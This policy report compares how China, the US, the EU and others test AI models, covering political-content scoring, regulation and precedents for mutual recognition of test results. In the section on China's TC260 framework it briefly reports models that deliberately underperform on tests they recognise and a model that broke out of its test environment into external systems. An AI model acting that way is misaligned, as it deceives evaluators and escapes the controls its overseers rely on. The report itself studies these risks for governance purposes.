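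The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A chatbot has to answer nearly all of these questions, so a developer cannot pass by making it decline every political one. At least 90% of the chatbot's answers in the content test also have to be free of the listed risks.

Much of the list would cause little dispute abroad, because most governments object to defamation, sex discrimination and leaks of personal data, though they may define them differently. The political items are more open to dispute, because an accurate account of an official scandal could count as harm to the national image. A single pass rate of 90% combines both kinds of item, so a foreign regulator who learns that a model passed cannot tell how well it protects privacy.

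Publishing a rate for each risk would help, but the samples are small. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on one type of discrimination, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. At a true rate of 90%, the sampling error on 25 answers is about 12 points either way. The overall rule could also hide a complete failure on one risk, since 25 bad answers out of 1,000 would lower a model's score by only 2.5 points.

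SAMR and SAC's standard prescribes the size and coverage of the question banks but not the questions, and testers must update the banks at least once a month, so two services that both score 92% may have answered entirely different questions. In a note to their English translation of the standard, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

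The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons or hacking, although "endangering national security" could cover both. Other Chinese tests are closer to what the Network does. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a state research academy's programme, which covers the security of coding models and includes automated safety tests of agents. Chinese and foreign testers would have less to disagree about on those subjects.

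### American tests of Chinese models

The US government also tests political content, but its labels are nearly the opposite. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of how closely Chinese models align with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI released its first results that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

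For the political part, CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations (Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*). It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American one in English and at least four times in Chinese.

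CAISI used a similar measure on an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and narratives since the DeepSeek report, so it warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly. Readers could have compared the models if CAISI had also reported results on the original 190 questions.

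The measure also has a construct validity problem. NIST describes a high score as heavy censorship, but the score measures agreement with talking points. A model could agree with a talking point because its developer suppressed other answers, or because that view is common in the Chinese text it learned from. A model that refused every question might score zero, even though refusal is the most obvious form of censorship.

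In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops models with few built-in refusals, attacks CAISI's report on DeepSeek as politics presented as science. He objects that CAISI did not test American models for American bias and that outsiders cannot reproduce its private benchmarks. He also says, wrongly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is free to download. His first objection is the strongest, because a test made up only of Chinese narratives can show that a model repeats them but not that it is politically neutral.

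The official presentation made this worse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Readers abroad had good reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek. CAISI later reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which counts in the centre's favour.

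Some state narratives are false, however, such as the denial that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a finding that a model repeats them does not depend on the grader's politics. A statement that Taiwan is part of China, by contrast, takes a position in a dispute over sovereignty. CAISI would make its results more persuasive abroad by reporting factual errors separately from disputed positions, because only the factual errors could belong to a common core.

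CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no narrative score, but the subject remains part of the center's remit under its new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the center's tasks, but no matching task for American systems.

### How answers change with developer and language

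Academic studies support CAISI's finding that the language of a question affects the answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Framing aligned with the Chinese state appeared in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese (3.38% against 4.87%), so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the effect. After the researchers controlled for where a model came from and how they asked the question, the odds of such framing were 3.67 times as high in Chinese as in English (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 4.20).

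China's rule against refusing political questions gives developers a reason to prefer reframing to refusal, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because the increase appeared in every model and was about the same size regardless of where the model came from. A more likely cause is the Chinese text used to train the models, much of which was written under Chinese media controls. The study's labelling is also a problem because the two AI judges that graded all the answers, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both come from American companies. They agreed on the direction of the effect, but models with similar training can apply the same standard for what counts as state framing.

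The effect also appears in Russian. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but prompt language clearly changes some political answers. However, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023), an older and broader study, found that translating survey questions did not reliably move a model's answers towards the opinions of people who speak the language.

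Differences between developers are harder to interpret. The Washington think tank CSIS tested seven models on foreign-policy decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis or join an alliance, and found notable variation. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* adds that DeepSeek-V3 tended towards escalation. Only one of the first seven models, Qwen2, was Chinese, so that comparison could not separate a country's influence from a company's. There is also no agreed right amount of escalation to score models against, even among American strategists.

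Researchers' own concerns also shape what they measure. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model on questions drawn from Chinese-language news, asked in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. Using the same questions in all three is a good way to isolate the effect of language. But the study rated answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States, and neither rating would detect an answer that uncritically repeated American government positions.

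### A common core, published items and plural labels

One response is to build a test from a common core and regional modules, as in the example of the two regions. Supporters of this design concede that part of the test has no internationally correct answer. The core also shrinks as more regions join. If each new region rejected 5% of the labels still in the core, eight more regions would reduce the 700 shared prompts to 700 × 0.95⁸, or about 464. Governments could also protect the core by keeping only its easiest items, on which every model scores close to 100%.

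Testers could instead publish every prompt, answer and label, so that each region can apply its own labels to the same outputs. In the example, B would not need to run the model if A had run all 1,000 prompts. Publication would answer Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks and let Chinese researchers check which of CAISI's labels they dispute. But testers would lose control over the headline score, because anyone could compute a different one, and developers could train on the published questions. Testers can't publish detailed prompts about weapons, but publication suits political questions well, and regions disagree most about how to label those.

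Pluralist test sets go further and collect several people's labels for every item. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo and colleagues asked large and varied groups of raters to judge the safety of the same chatbot conversations. One part of the dataset used raters from both the United States and India. The researchers kept the individual ratings instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. A regulator can use such data to see, for example, that 90% of raters in one country and 40% in another object to an answer. This method treats disagreement as part of the result rather than an error to remove. Collecting so many ratings is expensive, and the outcome depends on whom the researchers recruit. Raters may hide their views where the state punishes dissent, and even when they answer honestly, averaging can override the objections of a minority that an answer harms.

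A core with modules is the most practical of these designs for most shared testing, because a regulator can still use a single number for the part governments agree on. Published items and plural labels are most useful for deciding what belongs in the core.

### The human-rights objection

All these designs risk treating every region's labels as equally valid. If B's list consists of criticism of its government, a low score on B's module means the model lets people discuss politics. On this view, a testing body that reports B's module as a measure of safety is helping B's government censor its critics. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have ratified, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. It permits restrictions only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as national security or protecting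 other people's reputations. China has signed but not ratified the covenant.

The phrase "regional values" also obscures whose values they are. A ministry that lists forbidden subjects may not represent the people who want to ask about them, and those people may have no safe way to object. A test set labeled by ordinary residents would reveal some of these differences if the raters could answer freely.

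Human-rights law can rule out some labels, such as one that marks all criticism of the government as unacceptable, but it still leaves countries a wide choice. Germany and the United States have both ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, yet Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States generally protects it as speech. Democracies also disagree about blasphemy, pornography and insults to officials.

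A testing body can respect these limits by describing behaviour without endorsing the label. Anyone can verify that a model refuses 20% of the prompts on B's list, but calling that figure the model's safety score in region B means accepting B's view of what people should be allowed to ask. A joint report could give the refusal rate, name the authority that wrote the list, and leave the rate out of any overall score. Institutes should also be free to decline to run a module they consider a tool of censorship, even if they accept the same government's results on hacking.

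## Regional differences in regulation and legal tradition

Two governments can agree on what a test shows and still act on it very differently, because national law determines who must test and when, who checks the work, what consequences a result has, and who may read it. The table shows these rules as of early December 2026.

| | Who must test | When | Who checks | Legal effect of a result | Who may see it |
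| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, most advanced models | The developer | Before release and throughout the model's life | The European Commission's AI Office | Helps to show compliance; a bad one can lead to fines or withdrawal | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| US, federal | Nobody, though developers can volunteer | Before trusted partners get early access | National Security Agency and other agencies | None on release | Agencies and the developer |
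| California | Large developers, by their own published rules | Before release | The state attorney general, by enforcing the law | Fines for breaking those rules or misreporting | The public, with redactions |
| China | Providers of public services that can shape opinion | Before launch | The internet regulator | Needed for filing, which launch depends on | The regulator |
| South Korea, very large models | The developer | Throughout the model's life | The science ministry | Shows that the developer met its duty to manage risk | The ministry |

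### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, attack their safeguards, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These models can go on sale without prior approval. Developers that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before release, and in most cases also have outside evaluators test the model.

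These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The office can now demand documents, test a model if the documents are not enough, and make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

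The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The rules depend on harmonised standards, which private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their deadlines, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the missing standards and guidelines as the reason for the postponement (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Member states gave the change final approval on 29 June 2026. The rules now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

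The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only delayed the problem. The amendments did settle one question about supervision. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the AI Office will supervise some systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities keep areas such as policing, borders, courts and finance. A foreign institute that wants to share results on a frontier model therefore has one office to deal with, but it may have to deal with authorities in 27 countries if the results concern an AI system used by a bank or a border force.

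### The United States

The US government has no power to make a developer submit a model for testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme instead. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

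The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework in August, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the document was still secret on 10 September.

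The civilian testing centre, now called CAISSI, also works by agreement. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISSI published test results as recently as July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it money and attention.

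On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord does not name a common auditor or test method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony without signing.

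Officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to have met by then. Six auditors working to six sets of internal standards could produce reports that nobody can compare, even if each auditor is careful. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, so comparability may improve.

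Binding US rules come from the states. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical incidents, but developers still choose their own tests and thresholds. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

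California has also begun to regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws from September 2026. One requires auditors to register with the state from 2029, keep their reports for ten years and stay financially independent of their clients. The other creates a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed verifiers. The governor has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state also recommended safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, but these proposals are not law.

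### China

A chatbot provider in China needs the regulator's acceptance before launching its service. Under rules from 2023, a public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The provider runs the tests or hires someone to do so, and officials can test the service with their own questions. The tests follow the content-safety standard GB/T 45654-2025. In it, the market regulator and the Standardization Administration of China also suggest that providers retest whenever they update their models.

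TC260's guidance on wider risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version, published in September. It warns of models that recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, and of a model that broke out of its test environment into real external systems. Western institutes share both concerns. The framework also counts other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety, which no American tester would do.

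The framework has more influence than its status suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the second version was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean comparison, describes how the framework informs national standards, which in turn shape the industry rules that companies apply. One result may soon be a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which China is drafting, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI expects it to be the first of its kind anywhere. If the standard includes tests of whether agents escape their restrictions, China would have a binding rule on a subject that foreign institutes also measure.

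### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates AI use in ten "high-impact" fields such as health care, lending and hiring. It also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks and to send the ministry the results, so OhmyNews is a little unfair to complain that the Act looks only at where people use AI. OhmyNews also reports that companies have asked the government only about ten times whether a system falls within the high-impact fields. The ministry has promised a grace period before it fines anyone, so there is almost no record yet of how it treats developers' reports. Japan's 2025 AI law is softer still, asking companies to cooperate with the government and setting no penalties.

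### The traditions behind the rules

Of the systems compared here, only China's has something close to a requirement for approval before release, and it mainly controls what chatbots tell the public. The EU approves no frontier model in advance, so frontier AI doesn't fit well with the contrast lawyers often draw between Europe, where products must meet requirements before sale, and the United States, where courts award damages afterwards. That contrast is real but varies by product, since American regulators must approve medicines and aircraft before sale.

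The liability tradition can discourage testing. If a developer tests thoroughly and finds a danger, a victim's lawyers can use the record against it, whereas a developer that never tested can say it didn't know. A court may find that it should have tested, but the incentive is still poor. California's new audit laws create the opposite incentive, because a developer can reduce its liability by obtaining an audit. Whether this leads to better tests or only to more lenient auditors will depend on how strictly the state enforces auditors' independence.

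State and private bodies both shape standards in China and Europe, although standard-setting is said to be state-led in China and private in the West. In China, the standards committee TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC now exerts its influence through this committee instead of rushing out new binding law. But the 41 organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the police ministry. In Europe, private bodies write the standards, but a public authority orders them and gives them legal force. American companies have the most freedom because they write their own standards under the Accord.

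The line between binding law and guidance is also not very sharp. The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, yet a provider that ignores the standard will struggle to complete its filing. The EU's Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign has to prove its compliance some other way. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could matter a good deal to a government contractor.

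### One test report in three systems

Suppose a laboratory in London tests a new American model and reports that the model broke into 45 of 100 test systems and that specialists got past its safeguards in six hours. The report gives the method, settings, model version and uncertainty.

In the EU, the 45 has no automatic effect, because the AI Act contains no threshold for hacking. A developer that signed the Code has to consider such evidence when it judges whether the risk is acceptable under its own framework. The AI Office can disagree with that judgment. It could ask for the developer's own results, commission a second test, and eventually force the developer to strengthen its safeguards or take the model off the market. The London report would probably be grounds for opening an inquiry, but the AI Office would want its own evidence before imposing a fine.

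In Washington, the NSA would still run its classified benchmark, and even a "covered" model can go on sale. CAISSI could use the report to decide what to test next, and an auditor hired under the Accord could present it to the board. The report could have more legal effect in California. If the developer's published framework promises extra protection for a model this capable and the developer has not provided it, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though this is far less than the EU's maximum. The developer might face a larger threat years later if criminals used the model to shut down a hospital and the hospital's lawyers showed that the developer had read the report.

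In China the report would hardly count towards filing. GB/T 45654 sets pass rates for content and refusals, but none of its criteria covers a hacking score, and the leading American developers don't offer their models to the public there. Chinese officials would more likely read the report as a warning about a foreign threat. According to Outlook India, the state security minister has already written that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. If a Chinese company wanted to build a service on a downloadable model with the same score, the CAC could ask about the result, but no published rule sets a maximum score.

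### Which differences block shared evidence

All three governments could read the London report, and their different reactions don't make it less accurate. Shared evidence is therefore compatible with differences in legal effect, the size of fines, and whether a rule is binding, as well as with the EU's delay on high-risk uses. Legislators can also deliberately connect unequal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress has yet to pass a general AI law, so these clauses mostly have no federal standard to recognise. A similar clause could cover a foreign standard.

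Secrecy is a much more serious obstacle. If the NSA uses a classified benchmark and finds a model dangerous, an ally may hear the conclusion but cannot judge it, and other countries may hear nothing. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and its state-secrets rules are broad enough that a cautious laboratory would ask officials before sending anything abroad. The AI Act also protects trade secrets, but lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The other jurisdictions could copy that provision without changing their safety rules.

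Data localisation rules, which require certain data to stay inside a country, often don't prevent countries from sharing evaluation evidence. A table of scores contains no personal data, and testers can send questions to a model without moving its training data. The rules can restrict sharing when the evidence consists of users' conversations, medical records or the logs of a real incident. In those cases a local institute can run the analysis and export only the results, though foreign readers then have to trust the institute.

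They have little to base that trust on. No widely accepted accreditation yet covers laboratories that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this route does not cover frontier models. California has not yet started registering auditors, and its registration will cover audits of compliance with state law, which need not include testing a model's capabilities.

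The fourth obstacle is access. The AI Office can demand to test a model sold in Europe, while CAISSI and the British institute have to ask the developer. A country where the developer has no office and few customers may get no reply, and without access it cannot repeat even a small part of a foreign test to check the result. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISSI before release, which would remove this obstacle in the United States. An article in The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive as well as a safety concern, since large companies can absorb the cost more easily and cheap Chinese models might lose the American market.

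### The case for keeping different rules

Some people prefer to let AI rules vary by region. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), calls the American states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules for Congress to copy. He objects to a bill that would override state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same argument applies to countries. Nobody knows whether outside audits, inspections by a public office or published safety frameworks reduce harm most, and nobody could find out if every country had the same rule. But people can learn from these differences only if they can compare the outcomes. If California and the EU count incidents differently, a lower count in one doesn't show that its rules work better.

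Local conditions justify regional differences in some rules more than in others. South Korea can reasonably be most concerned about AI in its factories, and a country where most people use a downloaded model in a minority language will have problems that tests in English will not find. But a model's ability to break into a server is the same in every country.

Variety also protects against a mistake that everyone shares, because a second independent test can catch what the first one missed. But it also increases false alarms. If three regulators use unrelated methods, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one of them will wrongly flag a harmless model about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Variety also protects the world much less if the regulator that finds a danger doesn't tell the others, so supporters of regulatory diversity have as much reason to want shared evidence as supporters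 of uniform rules.

Different rules also mean repeated work. In the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association pointed to American states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the information they would need to do it. He warned that such conflicts burden small businesses most. The leading AI developers can pay for several sets of reports, but their safety specialists are in short supply, and reformatting results for each additional regulator takes time they could spend on new tests.

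The other common worry is that companies will move to the place with the weakest regulation. This is harder for products sold to the public, because the EU, China and South Korea apply their rules to whatever companies offer in their markets, wherever the developer is based. A company can launch late in a strict market or stay out of it, but it can't sell there under another country's rules. It has more choice over where to publish a model for download, and over where to train it and use it internally, which is when some of the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

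Companies can also choose when to release a system, and the EU's high-risk rules give them a reason to do so before December 2027. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, points out that the rules are not retroactive, so a hiring system that goes on sale before then may stay exempt indefinitely unless its maker substantially alters it.

Governments may also weaken their own rules to keep companies happy. American and European technology firms lobbied for the EU's delay, but the standards were also unfinished, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. Shared evidence would make this competition between governments more visible but would not end it. Voters could see that their government had accepted a model with a score that a neighbouring government considered too dangerous.

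### Rival organisations and missing capacity

Countries without a strong regulatory regime increasingly have a choice of groups to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, guided by the UN Charter, that will promote cooperation and "beneficial, safe and equitable" AI. China's foreign ministry presents it as a response to the wishes of developing countries and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI.

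So far, the Network works on test methods, while WAICO's announced aims are much broader and do not mention common tests. But TC260's framework describes WAICO as an authoritative and open platform and calls for closer alignment of AI strategies, rules and technical standards, which could later extend to testing. China also says that the UN should play the main role in AI governance, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), so it has not committed itself to WAICO alone. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) interprets the season's meetings as evidence that the two countries are moving further apart.

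Two organisations could still contribute to one body of evidence if both published their methods, because countries could then check one's results against the other's. The risk is that each organisation accepts only its own members' tests. A developing country that relied on Chinese models for its schools and American ones for its banks would then have two sets of results it could not compare.

Few countries could settle the matter with their own tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment excludes secret work,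 so it may underrate the United States, but it probably missed few well-equipped institutes in poor countries.

Money is a large part of the problem. If one run of a hacking benchmark costs $30,000, testing five models on ten such benchmarks for each of four updates a year would cost $6 million (5 × 10 × 4 × $30,000). CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so these tests would take more than half of it before staff costs. Most of the countries that WAICO hopes to attract could not afford them.

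Making evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies available to more countries, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend, would be a cheaper way to help. A small institute can then add tests in its own languages to results from elsewhere, but it would still depend on others for the models, the computers and the scores, as Kenya did in the Network's third exercise.

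## Precedents for accepting another country's tests

A country that relies on foreign test results needs a reason to trust them. Regulators of chemicals, measuring instruments, computer security and vehicles have each built arrangements that provide one, the oldest dating from 1958. The precedents also include two serious failures: a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States that mostly stalled, and the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

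### Chemical safety data

Testing a new pesticide ingredient for its effects on health and the environment costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Under the OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), a company can run these tests once and use the results in 45 countries.

Three decisions by the OECD's governing council created the system. In 1981 members agreed to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory had followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). A Test Guideline describes how to run one kind of test, for example how many animals to use and how long to expose them. GLP covers how the laboratory works, including calibrating equipment and archiving results. In 1989 members agreed that each country would inspect its own laboratories and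 answer other members' questions about them. In 1997 they opened the system to non-members. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* lists seven non-members that participate in full alongside the 38 members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, the world's largest chemical producer, has not joined in full.

Laboratory inspections matter because laboratories have cheated. The US Food and Drug Administration issued Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978 after its inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had fabricated results. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, inspectors from other countries also evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years. A Brazilian official who receives a Japanese study doesn't need to visit the laboratory, because Japanese inspectors have checked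 it and foreign inspectors have checked Japan's inspection programme. If a country rejects a study that followed the rules, the company that submitted it can report this to the OECD.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme, much of which depends on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, saves governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs of about €8 million. It also spares some 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests on new industrial chemicals. The OECD based its savings figure on industry surveys, from which it estimated that without the programme a second country would reject 35% of pesticide data and 30% of data on industrial chemicals, so companies would have to repeat those tests. The companies surveyed benefit from the programme and may have exaggerated. But even if the true shares were half as large, the programme would save about €150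 million a year.

Countries that accept the same data can still reach different decisions. The EU allows at most 0.1 micrograms of the weedkiller atrazine in a litre of drinking water and has withdrawn the product from sale. The United States allows 3 micrograms and still permits its use. Both regulators could accept a measurement of 1 microgram per litre, which is above the European limit but below the American one.

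Insisting on standard methods can exclude useful evidence, however. In 2009 Myers and colleagues argued that regulators had relied on a few industry-funded GLP studies to judge bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, and had given too little weight to many academic studies that found harm at low doses. GLP compliance shows that a laboratory kept proper records but not that it ran the most revealing test. An AI regulator that accepted only tests run to an agreed guideline might similarly ignore a university team that had found a new way past a model's safeguards.

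### National measurement institutes

In the 1990s, American companies operating abroad had to send instruments back to the United States for calibration to satisfy regulators. *The Case of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM)* (Cai, 2020) gives this as one reason for the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, named after the International Committee for Weights and Measures. The heads of measurement institutes from 38 countries signed the arrangement in October 1999. According to BIPM, the intergovernmental bureau that coordinates it, the arrangement covered 258 institutes by the end of 2025, including those of China and the United States.

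To have its measurements recognized, an institute that has signed must also run a quality system, compare its measurements with those of other institutes, and submit a list of what it can measure and with what uncertainty. Institutes in its own region and then in other regions review the list before BIPM publishes it. The public database now has 26,157 entries, each for a particular capability, so an institute may be recognized for weighing a kilogram but not for measuring ozone.

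The best evidence comes from key comparisons, in which institutes measure the same object. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, describe the steps:

1. A committee or BIPM appoints a pilot laboratory, which writes a protocol setting out what to measure and how to report it.
2. The pilot laboratory checks that the object, called a travelling standard, is stable enough to send round.
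3. Each institute measures the object and reports its result with a full account of the uncertainty. The pilot laboratory measures it repeatedly to detect any drift.
4. The pilot laboratory calculates a reference value and how far each institute is from it.
5. The participants review the draft, a committee of specialists approves it, and BIPM publishes every institute's result.

The kilogram offers a precedent for handling disagreement among the best laboratories. Since 2019 its definition has used the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics, so any institute with the right equipment can produce a kilogram independently. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026* (2026) reports that ten institutes, including the American and Chinese ones, compared their kilograms between September 2024 and December 2025. Six used one type of balance, the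 Chinese institute used another, and three used nearly perfect silicon spheres.

Countries' measurements of the kilogram still differ too much for each country to rely on its own, so they all use an agreed consensus value. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains how metrologists chose it. In the last three comparisons, the old metal prototype measured 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 micrograms lighter than the new kilogram, an average of about 15. The previous agreed figure was 7. Metrologists can limit each change to 5 micrograms to keep the world's mass scale stable, so they chose 12, with a standard uncertainty of 20. The agreed figure isn't their best current estimate, but they publish the calculation and the reason for the difference.

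The benefits are real but difficult to measure. The consulting firm KPMG estimated in 2002 that the arrangement saved each institute about €75,000 for every separate agreement it would otherwise have needed with another institute. Cai, an engineer at China's institute then on secondment to BIPM, puts the benefit to world trade at more than €2 billion in 2016, but that figure relies on an assumed percentage of exports. Specific examples are more persuasive. Kazakhstan accepts readings from over 300 sets of instruments on the gas pipelines that supply China because China's institute calibrated them. The American and European aviation regulators accept calibrations under the arrangement for instruments in aircraft repair shops.

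### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker writes a "security target" that lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory checks the product against the target, and a national body issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which took its wider form in May 2000, recognise one another's certificates. About thirty countries take part, but not China or Russia. A country without laboratories can join just to accept certificates, as Cyprus did in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

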